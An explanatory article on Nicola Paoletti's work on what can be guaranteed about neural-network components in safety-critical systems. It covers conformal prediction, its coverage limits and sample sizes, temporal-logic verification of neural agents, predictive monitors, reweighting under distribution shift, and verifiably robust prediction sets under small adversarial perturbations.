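# Nicola Paoletti on what can be certified about AI components in safety-critical systems

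## Paoletti's work and the two kinds of guarantee

Nicola Paoletti is a computer scientist who works on the safety and security of cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical processes. Examples include cars, pacemakers and insulin pumps. Many of these systems now contain neural networks, and Paoletti studies what can be guaranteed about them. Paoletti completed a doctorate at Camerino in Italy in 2014, held research posts at Oxford and Stony Brook and a lectureship at Royal Holloway, University of London, and is now Senior Lecturer in Computer Science and Deputy Head of the Software Systems group at King's College London, according to the college's staff profile, *Nicola Paoletti*. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, awarded more than £420,000 for a three-year project on attacks against the AI components of cardiac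 implants and artificial pancreas systems, which aims to improve security certification, according to King's College London's *Five King's scientists win prestigious New Investigator Awards* (2023). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy later gave £300,000 for a project with the engineer Osvaldo Simeone on monitors for language models, according to King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025).

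Most of Paoletti's published work is joint. The best overview of the earlier papers is a tutorial by Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*. Predictive monitoring means predicting, while a system runs, whether it will later violate a requirement. The sources from Paoletti alone are the slides of a talk at Oxford on 6 November 2025, *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, and a few press statements, which describe aims more than results. The slides cover more than the tutorial but often state a theorem in one line, so the detail has to come from the papers they cite.

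### A proof over a set, a probability over a distribution

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement for every input or state considered. In the tutorial's setting, a state may have several possible futures, and it passes only if every trajectory that starts there meets the requirement. The proof holds equally for rare and common states, but it doesn't cover states outside the set considered. Cairoli and colleagues also note that the proof is only as precise as the system's model is accurate.

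The statistical alternative gives a guarantee for states drawn at random from a chosen probability distribution. For each state, a monitor returns a set of possible verdicts, and this set contains the true verdict with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 1%, one state in a hundred may get a set that lacks the true verdict, with no indication of which state it is. Cairoli and colleagues mention two distributions that could be used, a uniform one over a bounded region or the frequencies with which a running system visits its states. A monitor whose sets contain the true verdict 99% of the time under one distribution may do much worse under the other.

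For an insulin pump, a proof might establish that no glucose reading between two stated limits can cause the modelled pump to give an overdose within the hour. A statistical guarantee might establish that the pump's warning system is right in 99% of situations like those in the trial data. In the Oxford slides, Paoletti describes moving from the first to the second as trading "hard" guarantees for probabilistic ones. The reason for the trade is that exact checking is usually too slow for a device in use.

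### Why accuracy and confidence scores fall short

The talk opens with a classifier that sorts MRI images into normal and cancer. Suppose it gets 90% of its test images right. Paoletti argues that a doctor looking at a new scan learns nothing from that figure about how reliable the prediction for that scan is. The doctor also needs to know how likely the other diagnosis is, or whether the scan rules it out.

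Paoletti argues that a neural network's confidence scores don't behave like probabilities, although they look like them. Neural classifiers usually produce a softmax score between 0 and 1 for each class, and these scores add up to one. But networks are often overconfident, both when they are right and when they are wrong, so a score of 0.95 need not mean that 95% of such predictions are correct.

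Paoletti's slides cover two other ways researchers have tried to fix this. A Bayesian neural network has probability distributions in place of fixed weights, and learns them from a prior belief plus the data. Paoletti objects that its correctness depends on the choice of prior, that its guarantees are only asymptotic (they hold in the limit of infinite data), and that precise inference is feasible only for small models, so practitioners resort to approximations. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on different random subsets of the data or from different random starting weights, and the disagreement between them measures uncertainty. Paoletti objects that deep ensembles have no correctness guarantees and require a lot of computation.

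These objections concern whether either method can provide guarantees. The uncertainty estimates may still be useful, as the tutorial suggests. Cairoli and colleagues write that Bayesian uncertainty "offers no guarantees per se", then propose using it to widen or narrow the prediction intervals of a second method that does provide a guarantee.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

That second method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in the late 1990s. It turns a model's single prediction into a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It needs a trained model, an acceptable error rate α, and a calibration set of n labelled examples that the developers hold back from training. The version in the slides works as follows.

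1. Choose a score S(x, y) that is high when output y fits input x badly, according to the model. For classification the usual choice is one minus the softmax score of class y. For regression, where the output is a number, it is the distance between y and the model's prediction.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Add one more score to stand for the new case. Nobody knows its correct answer yet, so give it the worst possible value, infinity.
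4. Sort the n + 1 scores and take as threshold the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For the new input, keep every output whose score is at or below the threshold. These outputs form the prediction set.

With 99 calibration scans and a 10% error rate, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score. Suppose that score is 0.7. If the network gives a new scan 0.8 for normal and 0.2 for cancer, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, and the prediction set is {normal}. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, both scores are below 0.7 and the set contains both diagnoses. Cairoli and colleagues treat a prediction as reliable only if the set has exactly one member. Two members mean the answer is ambiguous, and an empty set means no answer looks plausible.

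The 90% comes from a symmetry. If the new scan is the same sort of scan as the 99 calibration scans, its true score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those it is no higher than the threshold. (Ties can only raise the coverage.) This holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the sets are then random collections of labels, large enough to contain the right one often enough. A bad model produces larger sets, and a set that contains every label doesn't help a doctor.

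The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test data would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive states of one running system generally are not, because each depends on the one before. A change in the data after calibration also breaks the assumption and can lower coverage.

### How much data a small error rate needs

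The slides remark that small calibration sets lead to large prediction sets, without giving a minimum size. A minimum follows from the rank rule, and the arithmetic here is an inference from that rule, not a result that Paoletti or the co-authors state. If the rank in step 4 exceeds n, the threshold is the added infinite score, every output passes, and the prediction set is worthless. A finite threshold therefore requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

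n ≥ 1/α − 1.

An error rate of 10% needs at least 9 calibration points, and 1% needs 99. An error rate of 1 in 10,000, which is not especially strict for a device that makes a decision every few minutes, needs 9,999. With exactly 9,999 points, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single odd example determines the width of every prediction set.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, whereas a real device gets only one. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 calibration points and a target error rate of 10%, actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Paoletti calls this variability negligible once the calibration set is big enough, but a small target error rate requires a very large set. Applying Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for the spread to 9,999 points and a target of 1 in 10,000 gives a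 37% chance that the finished device errs more often than the target, and about a 14% chance that it errs more than twice as often.

Developers can protect against an unlucky draw by calibrating to a stricter level than the one they need. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a binomial formula for this. For a target of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence that this particular device meets it, the requirement rises to roughly 30,000 calibration points, again with the largest score as threshold. Gathering that many labelled examples may be easy in a simulator, but it probably isn't possible for patients with a rare arrhythmia.

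### Average coverage and the patient in the room

Coverage is also an average over new cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If patients under 25 make up 4% of the total, the ranges can be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% marginal coverage, as long as they are right for 99% of the other patients.

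Paoletti's complaint that average test accuracy is a poor guide to any one scan also applies to the basic conformal guarantee. The method adds a set of possible diagnoses whose size can vary from case to case. A large set is a warning, but a small one is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, half of all scans get both, and none gets an empty set. Sets with both diagnoses always include the correct one, so at 90% coverage overall, as many as 20% of the single-diagnosis answers may be wrong, and a doctor would act on those single-diagnosis answers. Angelopoulos and Bates propose measuring coverage separately for each set size, which would reveal the higher error rate.

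In a safety monitor, the neglected group can be the dangerous cases. For example, suppose 4% of a system's states lead to a violation, and a useless model gives every state a 0.97 probability of being safe and a 0.03 probability of violation. Calibrated at a 5% error rate, the model returns {safe} every time. Its coverage is 96%, above the 95% target, but it misses every violation. Real models are better than this one, but Cairoli and colleagues warn that on unbalanced data the error rate tends to be higher for the minority class.

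The remedy in the talk is group-conditional coverage, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction. Developers divide the calibration data into groups, for instance by age, sex or diagnosis, and compute a separate threshold for each. They then apply to each new case the threshold of its group, so coverage reaches 1 − α within every group. Groups can also follow the true label. Since the label of a new case is unknown, the method tests each candidate label against that label's threshold. For the useless monitor, violations now have a separate threshold of 0.97, and every state gets the set {safe, violation}. This does not improve the model, but it reveals that the model cannot distinguish safe states from violations.

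A patient might reasonably want more than this, namely 95% coverage for people exactly like them, with their age, history and symptoms. This is conditional coverage, which requires the probability to hold separately at each value of the input x. The talk cites Vovk and Barber and colleagues for a proof that, if x is continuous, no method can guarantee conditional coverage with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution unless it returns trivial sets. For regression, a trivial set is an interval that has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. For classification, it is a set that includes each label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α.

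*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof. For any input x and any output y, however absurd, there is a possible second world identical to the real one except that the exact pair (x, y) occurs with some minute probability. In that world, y is practically always the right answer at x, so a method that guarantees conditional coverage in all worlds has to include y in its prediction set there. But the calibration data from the two worlds will almost certainly look the same, so the method cannot distinguish them and has to include y at x in the real world too. The same argument applies to every other y, so the set at x has to include every possible output. A method with this guarantee returns these uninformative sets even when the real distribution is smooth and well behaved.

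One compromise is to ask for coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, a tenth of the population, without naming the groups beforehand. Barber and colleagues show that this fails too, because no method does essentially better than ordinary conformal prediction run at a far stricter level. For 95% coverage and groups of one tenth, that means 99.5% intervals for everybody. Other compromises have smaller drawbacks. If the distribution is smooth, some methods achieve correct conditional coverage as the data grow, but someone then has to defend the smoothness assumption. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several weaker definitions of conditional validity, including coverage by group and by label, that researchers now use to get partly around the impossibility.

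For a medical device, then, someone has to decide before calibration which groups of patients matter, and the sample-size rule applies to each group separately. With a 1% error rate, a group that makes up 2% of patients needs 99 calibration points, which means recruiting about 5,000 people if the trial doesn't select patients by group.

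## Exact verification and the faster checks that replace it

A neural controller makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify the whole series instead of a single output. Their systems contain one or more agents, each controlled by a neural network that can remember earlier observations. The environment may respond to the same action in different ways, for instance because of wind, and a proof has to cover every possible response.

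The requirements are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "at the next step", "always", "eventually" and "until". "The pole is upright in ten steps" is a bounded requirement, because it can be checked after a fixed number of steps. "The pole always stays upright" is unbounded. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can determine whether any given bounded requirement holds for the systems they consider, but that no algorithm can do this for every unbounded requirement.

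These results apply to systems with piecewise-linear equations. Networks of ReLU units are piecewise linear, since a ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The benchmarks' equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, which are not piecewise linear, so the authors approximated the equations with piecewise-linear ones. The proofs are therefore about the approximated environments.

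### How the method bounds behaviour over time

The faster of two methods in the paper tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every quantity in the system. It starts from the ranges of the initial states, computes the ranges they allow one step later, and repeats. If the final ranges meet the requirement, the system does too. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never classifies a system as safe if it can violate the requirement. But the ranges don't account for how quantities depend on each other, so they can grow too wide, and the method may return "unknown" for a safe system.

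A toy network in the paper shows how this happens. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and an output that should stay at or below 2. At each step it computes a = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), then adds a − b to the previous output and replaces a negative result with zero. The method bounds a and b separately, taking a as high as 1 and b as low as 0, so its upper limit for the output rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. It therefore proves the requirement for step two but not for step three. In fact, b is never smaller than a, so the output is always zero.

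The slower, exact method uses mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 when the unit passes its input on and 0 when it blocks it. The equations for all time steps are combined into one problem, and a solver searches for the worst case. Each unit adds an on/off choice at every step, and each choice can double the number of combinations. To reduce that number, the authors first compute the ranges and fix any unit that must always be on or always be off. In the toy network, the unit that computes b never has a negative input, so it adds no choice.

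Unbounded requirements need other methods. To prove an "always" requirement, the algorithm looks for a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can't leave. If every state in the set meets the requirement, the system meets it forever. To refute an "eventually" requirement, the algorithm looks for a path that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal, because the system could repeat that loop forever. Either search may end without an answer.

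### What the proofs cost

Hosseini and colleagues ran the checks on a workstation with a 16-core processor and stopped any check that reached 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). The table gives some of their results for single agents. Where a row covers several checks, those checks differ in how strict the requirement was.

| Task | Recurrent layers | Requirement | Steps searched | Running time |
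|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole to balance | two of 16 neurons | pole and cart always stay within limits | up to 9 | under 12 seconds |
| Cart with a pole to balance | one of 32 neurons | the same | up to 9 | 41 seconds and 2 hours 6 minutes; two of four checks timed out |
| Pendulum | one of 20 neurons | eventually swings upright | up to 20 | 36 minutes to 1 hour 55 minutes |
| Pendulum | two of 10 neurons | the same | up to 20 | 2 hours 24 minutes; three of four checks timed out |
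| Lunar lander | two of 32 neurons | tilt within a limit at step 10 | 10 | 7 to 9 minutes |

A network's size alone doesn't predict how long its proofs take. The cart controller with two layers of 16 neurons has as many recurrent neurons as the one with a single layer of 32, yet its proofs took seconds. Proof time also depends heavily on the number of steps. For the lunar lander, it rose from under 40 seconds at step 4 to between 396 and 553 seconds at step 10. In a test where two or four agents had to reach landmarks, it grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

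The abstract claims an improvement of an order of magnitude over earlier methods for bounded requirements. On the lunar lander, that is true of the first two steps, where the range method often suffices, but at step 10 the new method is 3.5 to 4 times faster than the best earlier one. An older method from 2019 took more than two hours for step 5 and timed out at step 6, so the methods have improved, but the networks still have only a few dozen neurons.

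*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), which Paoletti wrote with Matthew Wicker and others, deals with systems whose equations of motion are unknown and must be learned from data by a Bayesian neural network. The method then computes a lower bound on the probability that a controller reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states. This certificate applies only to the learned model, so even with a bound of 0.95, a real system that behaves differently may fail more than 5% of the time.

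### Training a network to imitate the checker

Paoletti's slides propose trading hard guarantees for probabilistic ones. To do this, developers run the model checker (a formal verification program) only in advance. They sample many states of the system, have the checker label each one safe or unsafe, and train a neural network to predict the label. They then calibrate the network by conformal prediction on labelled states held out from training. In use, the monitor runs the network once for each state. The time this takes depends on the size of the network, not on the complexity of the monitored system.

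The guarantee covers the monitor's agreement with the checker. Cairoli and colleagues note in the tutorial that no existing checker for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches is both sound and complete (able to confirm every safe system). They treat an "unknown" verdict as unsafe, which may cause false alarms but doesn't make an unsafe state look safe. An error in the checker's model of the system is more serious. If the model underestimates how fast a patient absorbs insulin, the monitor learns the same mistake, and calibration can't reveal it because the calibration labels come from the same model.

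The early versions, from 2018 on, predicted whether the system can reach an unsafe state within a given time. They assumed that the monitor has access to the complete state. A 2021 extension works with partial and noisy measurements. Since one measurement may fit several states, the monitor receives a sequence of measurements. It either predicts directly whether an unsafe state is reachable or first reconstructs the states. The extension covers only deterministic systems, in which each state has a single future.

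Because the network will sometimes be wrong, the monitor also rejects verdicts that look unreliable. It computes a p-value for each of the two verdicts, which is roughly the share of calibration examples whose scores were at least as bad. The p-value of the predicted verdict is called its credibility, and one minus the p-value of the other verdict is its confidence. If "safe" has a p-value of 0.6 and "unsafe" has one of 0.02, the credibility is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.98, and the prediction set contains only "safe" for any error rate between 2% and 60%. If the p-values were 0.6 and 0.5, the verdicts would be hard to tell apart. If they were 0.03 and 0.01, neither verdict would fit the calibration data.

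Cairoli and colleagues train a second classifier, on further labelled states, to recognise the combinations of confidence and credibility that go with errors, rather than fixing the cut-offs by hand. Developers can also have the checker label more states of the kind the monitor rejects and then retrain the network. But the conformal guarantee doesn't carry over to the verdicts the monitor accepts, just as it doesn't carry over to scans that get a single diagnosis.

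### From a verdict to a safety margin

A yes/no answer is the same whether a system meets a requirement narrowly or comfortably. Later monitors therefore use signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles LTL but describes measured quantities over stretches of time. STL also defines a number called robustness, which is how far the signal could shift before the verdict changes. Take the requirement that a patient's glucose stays at or above 70 for the next hour. If the readings are 110, 85 and 74, the margins are 40, 15 and 4, and the robustness is the smallest margin, 4. If the last reading were 66, the robustness would be −4, with the negative sign indicating a violation. For a requirement that glucose reaches 70 at least once, the robustness would be the largest margin instead.

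In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) predict robustness for systems that evolve at random, so one state has many possible futures, each with its own robustness. They simulate 50 futures from each sampled state and train a network to predict the values below which 5% and 95% of the results fall. Calibration then moves both ends of this interval by the same amount, outwards if the interval was too narrow and inwards if it was too wide. The final interval contains the robustness of a random future with 90% probability. The monitor predicts "safe" if the interval lies wholly above zero and "unsafe" if it lies wholly below. If the interval contains zero, the state is risky.

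The tests covered simulated anaesthesia delivery, a heated tank, buildings with up to eight heated rooms and networks of up to six genes. The monitor was small, with three layers of 20 neurons. Coverage was between about 88% and 92%, against a target of 90%. The intervals were on average 34% wider than the range that held 90% of the simulated results, and 170% wider in the worst case, an anaesthesia requirement. A prediction took microseconds on a graphics processor, but training took between 30 minutes and 6 hours, and generating the data took around 20 hours for the largest models.

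The monitor labelled fewer than 4% of test states "safe" when they were risky or unsafe. This is a share of all test states, so it doesn't measure how many of the dangerous ones the monitor missed. If 5% of the states were dangerous, a rate of 3% would mean that it missed more than half of them. The test states were drawn independently. When the authors ran the monitor along single trajectories, where exchangeability fails, the intervals tended to be slightly too narrow or too wide.

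Each monitor works for one requirement. To monitor two requirements together, Cairoli and colleagues propose taking the union of the two intervals. They state that the union keeps the 90% coverage, but this does not hold in general. The robustness of the combination is the smaller of the two requirements' values. If one requirement's robustness falls below both intervals in 10% of futures, and the other's does so in a different 10%, the combined robustness falls outside the union in 20% of futures. In the experiments, the union did cover more than 90%. They also propose combining the networks' predictions and calibrating the result afresh, which avoids the problem but needs new calibration data.

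### Predicting the trajectory instead

At about the same time, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival approach in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. They train a network to predict the system's next states from those observed so far, then evaluate the requirement on the predicted trajectory. This needs recorded trajectories but no model checker. The network is trained without using the requirement, so a new requirement means recalibrating but not retraining. Unlike the monitors of Cairoli and colleagues, the method does not require the current state to contain everything relevant to the future.

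Lindemann and colleagues offer two ways to account for prediction errors. The direct method measures how far the predicted robustness exceeded the true robustness on calibration trajectories. For example, if the excess was at most 3 in 95% of cases, after the usual conformal correction, the monitor passes a trajectory only when its predicted robustness is above 3. The indirect method bounds the prediction error at each future time step and computes the lowest robustness possible within those bounds. It is more conservative, but it shows which part of a requirement is at risk of being violated.

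It also needs much more data, because the bounds for all steps must hold at once and the method divides the error rate among them. In a test on a simulated F-16, the monitor looked 200 steps (two seconds) ahead with an error rate of 5%, which leaves 0.025% for each step. By the sample-size rule for conformal prediction, a finite bound then requires at least 3,999 calibration trajectories, whereas the direct method needs 19. The authors had 5,680 for the F-16 but only 200 for a simulated self-driving car, so they used only the direct method for the car.

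In 100 test flights, none that passed either method's check went on to violate the altitude requirement. In 200 test drives, one violated a basic lane-keeping requirement after passing the check for it. These are good results, though the share of failures among the trajectories that pass can exceed 5%.

The direct method subtracts the same margin from every prediction. The quantile method of Cairoli and colleagues can give a wide interval in a difficult state and a narrow one in an easy state, but it needs a new network for each requirement. A single predicted trajectory is also a poor description of a car that may turn left or right, because the average of the two turns may be a path no driver would take.

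### A rare danger that average coverage hides

Suppose that in 2% of an insulin pump's states the patient has just exercised hard, and glucose will soon fall too low. The monitor's network was trained on few such states and predicts intervals well above zero for them. If the intervals cover 92% of futures in all other states, overall coverage is still just over 90%, yet the monitor predicts "safe" every time the patient is in this danger. A sound checker whose model includes the effect of exercise would never certify those states as safe, however rare they are.

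Rejection may not help, because the monitor derives confidence and credibility from the network's own scores. A yes/no monitor that is confidently wrong after exercise therefore gets high values for both. The separate threshold for violations helps, but at a 10% error rate the prediction set can still omit one violation in ten. Paoletti's slides add localised conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration examples close to the current state. This weighting can widen the interval after exercise if the calibration data include enough similar states.

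*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi, Lindemann and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem for systems with distinct kinds of behaviour, or modes. Its method also predicts trajectories. For example, a car at a crossroads may turn left, turn right or go straight, and the right turn may be illegal. A single interval for all three modes ranges from safe to unsafe, so it is little use to the driver. It can also hide errors in a rare mode.

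The method trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts them by mode, and each mode gets its own interval, calibrated separately. A new requirement means recalibrating, but not training a new diffusion model. Training took about three minutes. The authors say generating trajectories is fast but don't report the time per prediction.

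They compared the total width of the intervals with that of a single interval for all modes. In three of five cases, the width fell by between 43% and 53%. In a fourth, where a car had to keep its distance from another car, it rose by 18%. In the fifth, where a robot moved among obstacles and had two rarely used routes, the average width was infinite. They attribute this to too little data for the rare modes, which fits the sample-size rule. They also report that every mode reached the 90% target, but their lowest figure is 86.2%, for one of the rare routes, a shortfall that could be due to chance.

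An infinite interval at least indicates that the monitor has too little data about a mode to call it safe. This only works if the danger corresponds to a mode that the classifier can recognise. If the classifier treats a drive on ice as an ordinary left turn, the icy drives get the same interval as all other left turns, and average coverage can again hide poor coverage on the icy ones.

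## When the data change or an attacker changes them

A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the calibration data and the data encountered in use, breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs. Paoletti's slides describe such shifts as "more frequent than not" but give no figures. The causes are ordinary events, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, a trial recruiting younger patients than the clinic treats, or a manufacturer updating a car's software.

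Paoletti distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a glucose monitor may move from a trial with mostly young adults to a clinic for the elderly. This is covariate shift if patients of the same age with the same readings still face the same risks. Under concept drift, the mix of inputs stays the same but the answers change. For instance, a new insulin may act faster, so the same readings are now followed by lower glucose.

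### Reweighting the calibration data

Paoletti presents a remedy that Ryan Tibshirani and others published in 2019. Calibration examples count for more if they are more common in the new setting. The weight of an example is its density ratio,

w(x, y) = p_new(x, y) / p_old(x, y),

which is how many times as likely the pair (x, y) is in the new setting as in the old one. The rest of the method stays the same, except that each score now counts in proportion to its weight. The infinite score that stands for the new case gets the new case's weight.

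Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 65, but half of the clinic's patients are 65 or older. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the weights add up to 100. For a new older patient, the infinite score makes up 2.5/102.5, or 2.4%, of the total weight, compared with 1% without reweighting. At an error rate of 2%, the older patient therefore gets an infinite interval. Reweighting corrects the mix of patients, but the calibration set still contains only 20 older people.

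Under covariate shift, the ratio depends only on x, so developers can estimate it from the new inputs without knowing the answers. In the example, they need only the ages of the clinic's patients. Concept drift is harder to handle because developers have to know how the answers have changed. That usually takes labelled data from the new setting, and with enough of those data they could recalibrate instead. The threshold also depends on the candidate answer, so a program has to test every candidate separately, which is easy with two diagnoses but impossible with all the paths a car might take.

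Either way, the old data must include every kind of case that can occur in the new setting. If the trial had no patients over 65, weighting the data could not make up for their absence.

### Predicting a new driving policy from old drives

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) applies reweighting to a form of concept drift that developers cause themselves. The developers have recordings of a car under its old policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and want to predict what will happen under a new one. Collecting calibration data by driving with the new policy would expose people to the crashes the developers want to rule out. The car starts in the same situations under both policies, but what follows is different, including the movements of other cars, because their drivers react.

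Computing the density ratio would seem to require a model of the physics and of every other driver. Earlier methods, for single agents, did estimate the ratio from a learned model, and errors in the estimate can lower coverage by up to half their average size. Kuipers and colleagues avoid the estimate by predicting the car's own actions together with the trajectories. The probability of a recording is then a product of terms for the physics, the other drivers and the car's own choices. Only the car's choices depend on its policy, so the other terms cancel and leave

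w = product over all steps of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state).

The developers know both policies, so they can compute this exactly. The old policy must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take, which developers can arrange by adding noise to it. The terms for the other drivers cancel only if those drivers don't change their policies. If they learn that the new car always gives way and begin to cut in, the formula no longer holds.

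The weights can become very large. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a sequence, the weight is 16 after four steps and 4,096 after twelve. At an error rate of 5%, a candidate trajectory passes automatically once its weight exceeds 1/19 of the total weight of the calibration data.

To avoid testing every candidate trajectory, Kuipers and colleagues use the fact that a higher weight gives a higher threshold. They look for the largest weight of any trajectory that belongs in the prediction region and use the threshold for that weight for all trajectories. The resulting region contains the exact one. To find the largest weight, they simulate trajectories under the new policy, keep those that pass the conformal test and take the highest weight among them. Finding one trajectory with a high weight is enough to include all the acceptable ones with lower weights,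 so this search is far easier than searching for the region itself. But it can miss the true maximum, and the region may then be too small.

The test used a racing simulator with one controlled car and two opponents. The old policy took a random action with probability 0.2, and the new ones with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. The task was to predict the positions of all three cars over four time steps, with a target coverage of 95%.

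| Chance of a random action under the new policy | Ordinary method, calibrated on the old policy | New method | Ordinary method, calibrated on the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.26% | 95.02% | 94.22% |
| 0.4 | 94.32% | 94.94% | 94.45% |
| 0.5 | 93.92% | 94.78% | 94.24% |
| 0.6 | 93.79% | 95.23% | 94.39% |
| 0.7 | 92.99% | 95.51% | 94.16% |

The new method stayed close to the target, though slightly below it in two of the five cases. But the test was mild. At the largest shift, the ordinary method missed the target by two percentage points, and the shift accounts for only about 1.2 of them. Even calibration on data from the new policy, which developers would not have in practice, fell short of 95%. The new method had higher coverage than that calibration because its thresholds were 2% to 6% higher, which makes the regions larger.

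The races also avoided a difficulty that developers would face, because the search used trajectories from the true simulator. Developers with only old recordings would have to learn a model of the environment and of the other drivers. Kuipers and colleagues learned models of the environment and the other agents in a second test, in which three agents had to spread out over three landmarks and one of them changed its policy. The regions had up to 72 dimensions. The ordinary method's coverage fell by as much as 20 percentage points. The new method kept 95% coverage until the changed policy had a 20% chance of overriding its choice with a fixed action. At larger shifts it fell below the target, though by much less than the ordinary method. They attribute the shortfall to searches that missed the largest weight. Up to 6.6% of test cases also got infinite regions.

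The proof of 95% coverage therefore depends on finding the true maximum, and the method doesn't bound how far a search with a learned model may fall short of it. An engineer could check the result only by driving with the new policy.

### Prediction sets for attacked inputs

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that alters a network's output. Reweighting doesn't help, because nobody knows the distribution of inputs that an attacker will produce. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024; the slides list a 2026 journal version), Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, including Paoletti, prepare for every change up to a fixed size, the attack budget ε. Their method, VRCP, uses a network verifier to compute how high or low each score can go when the input changes by at most ε. This computation covers a single output, not a controller's long series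 of decisions, but it can still be slow.

One variant, VRCP-I, runs the verifier at inference time, when a new input arrives. It includes a label if the lowest possible score for that label is at or below the ordinary threshold. The slides work through an example with three classes and a threshold of 0.75:

| Class | Score of the received image | Possible scores within the budget | Ordinary set | VRCP-I set |
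|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 to 0.94 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.99 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.79 | yes | yes |

The ordinary set contains only class 3. But class 1 may have scored as low as 0.23 on the original image, so VRCP-I includes it as well. Class 2 stays out because no image within the budget gives it a score below 0.79. The guarantee follows from the ordinary one, under which the correct label's score on the original image is low enough for inclusion with probability at least 1 − α. The original image is within ε of the received one, so the label's lowest possible score can't be higher than its score on the original.

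The other variant, VRCP-C, runs the verifier only during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with the highest score an attacker could cause, which raises the threshold. If the image in the table were a calibration example of class 3, its score would be 0.79 instead of 0.28. In use, the device compares ordinary scores with the higher threshold, so it needs no verifier. But changing the attack budget requires a new calibration, whereas VRCP-I can use a different budget for each input.

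The choice matters because of running time. Jeary and colleagues report about 0.5 seconds per image for the network they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 7.2 seconds for a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, which is too long for a car to wait for a prediction. At the slower rate, VRCP-C would take about nine hours to process the 4,500 calibration images one after another, but would then add no delay in use.

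The table shows coverage (target 90%) and average set size under attack. The last column shows the better of two versions of randomised smoothing, an older approach that averages the score over many noisy copies of the input so that a small change can't affect the average much. The other version returned every label for every image.

| Images | Classes | Ordinary method | VRCP-I | VRCP-C | Smoothing |
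|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 98.6%, 4.5 labels | 99.5%, 5.0 labels | 98.3%, 8.4 labels |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 89.0%, 6.7 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 92.5%, 26.4 labels |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.6%, 38.2 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels | 93.1%, 90.6 labels |

Both variants keep their guarantee, but their prediction sets are about two to three and a half times as large as the ordinary ones, and the attack lowered the ordinary method's coverage by only one to two percentage points. VRCP helped more in regression tests, where networks predicted the total reward in simulated games. In one game, the largest attack cut ordinary coverage to 74.5%, while VRCP-I and VRCP-C reached 98.5% and 96.6%, with intervals 74% and 64% longer than the ordinary ones.

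The guarantee covers only changes within the budget, and the budgets in the image tests were tiny. For CIFAR-10, the budget ε, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, was 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the image can alter each value by about a seventh of one brightness level on a 256-level scale. A sticker on a road sign or a differently adjusted scanner changes an image far more. The original images must also be exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which images to submit.

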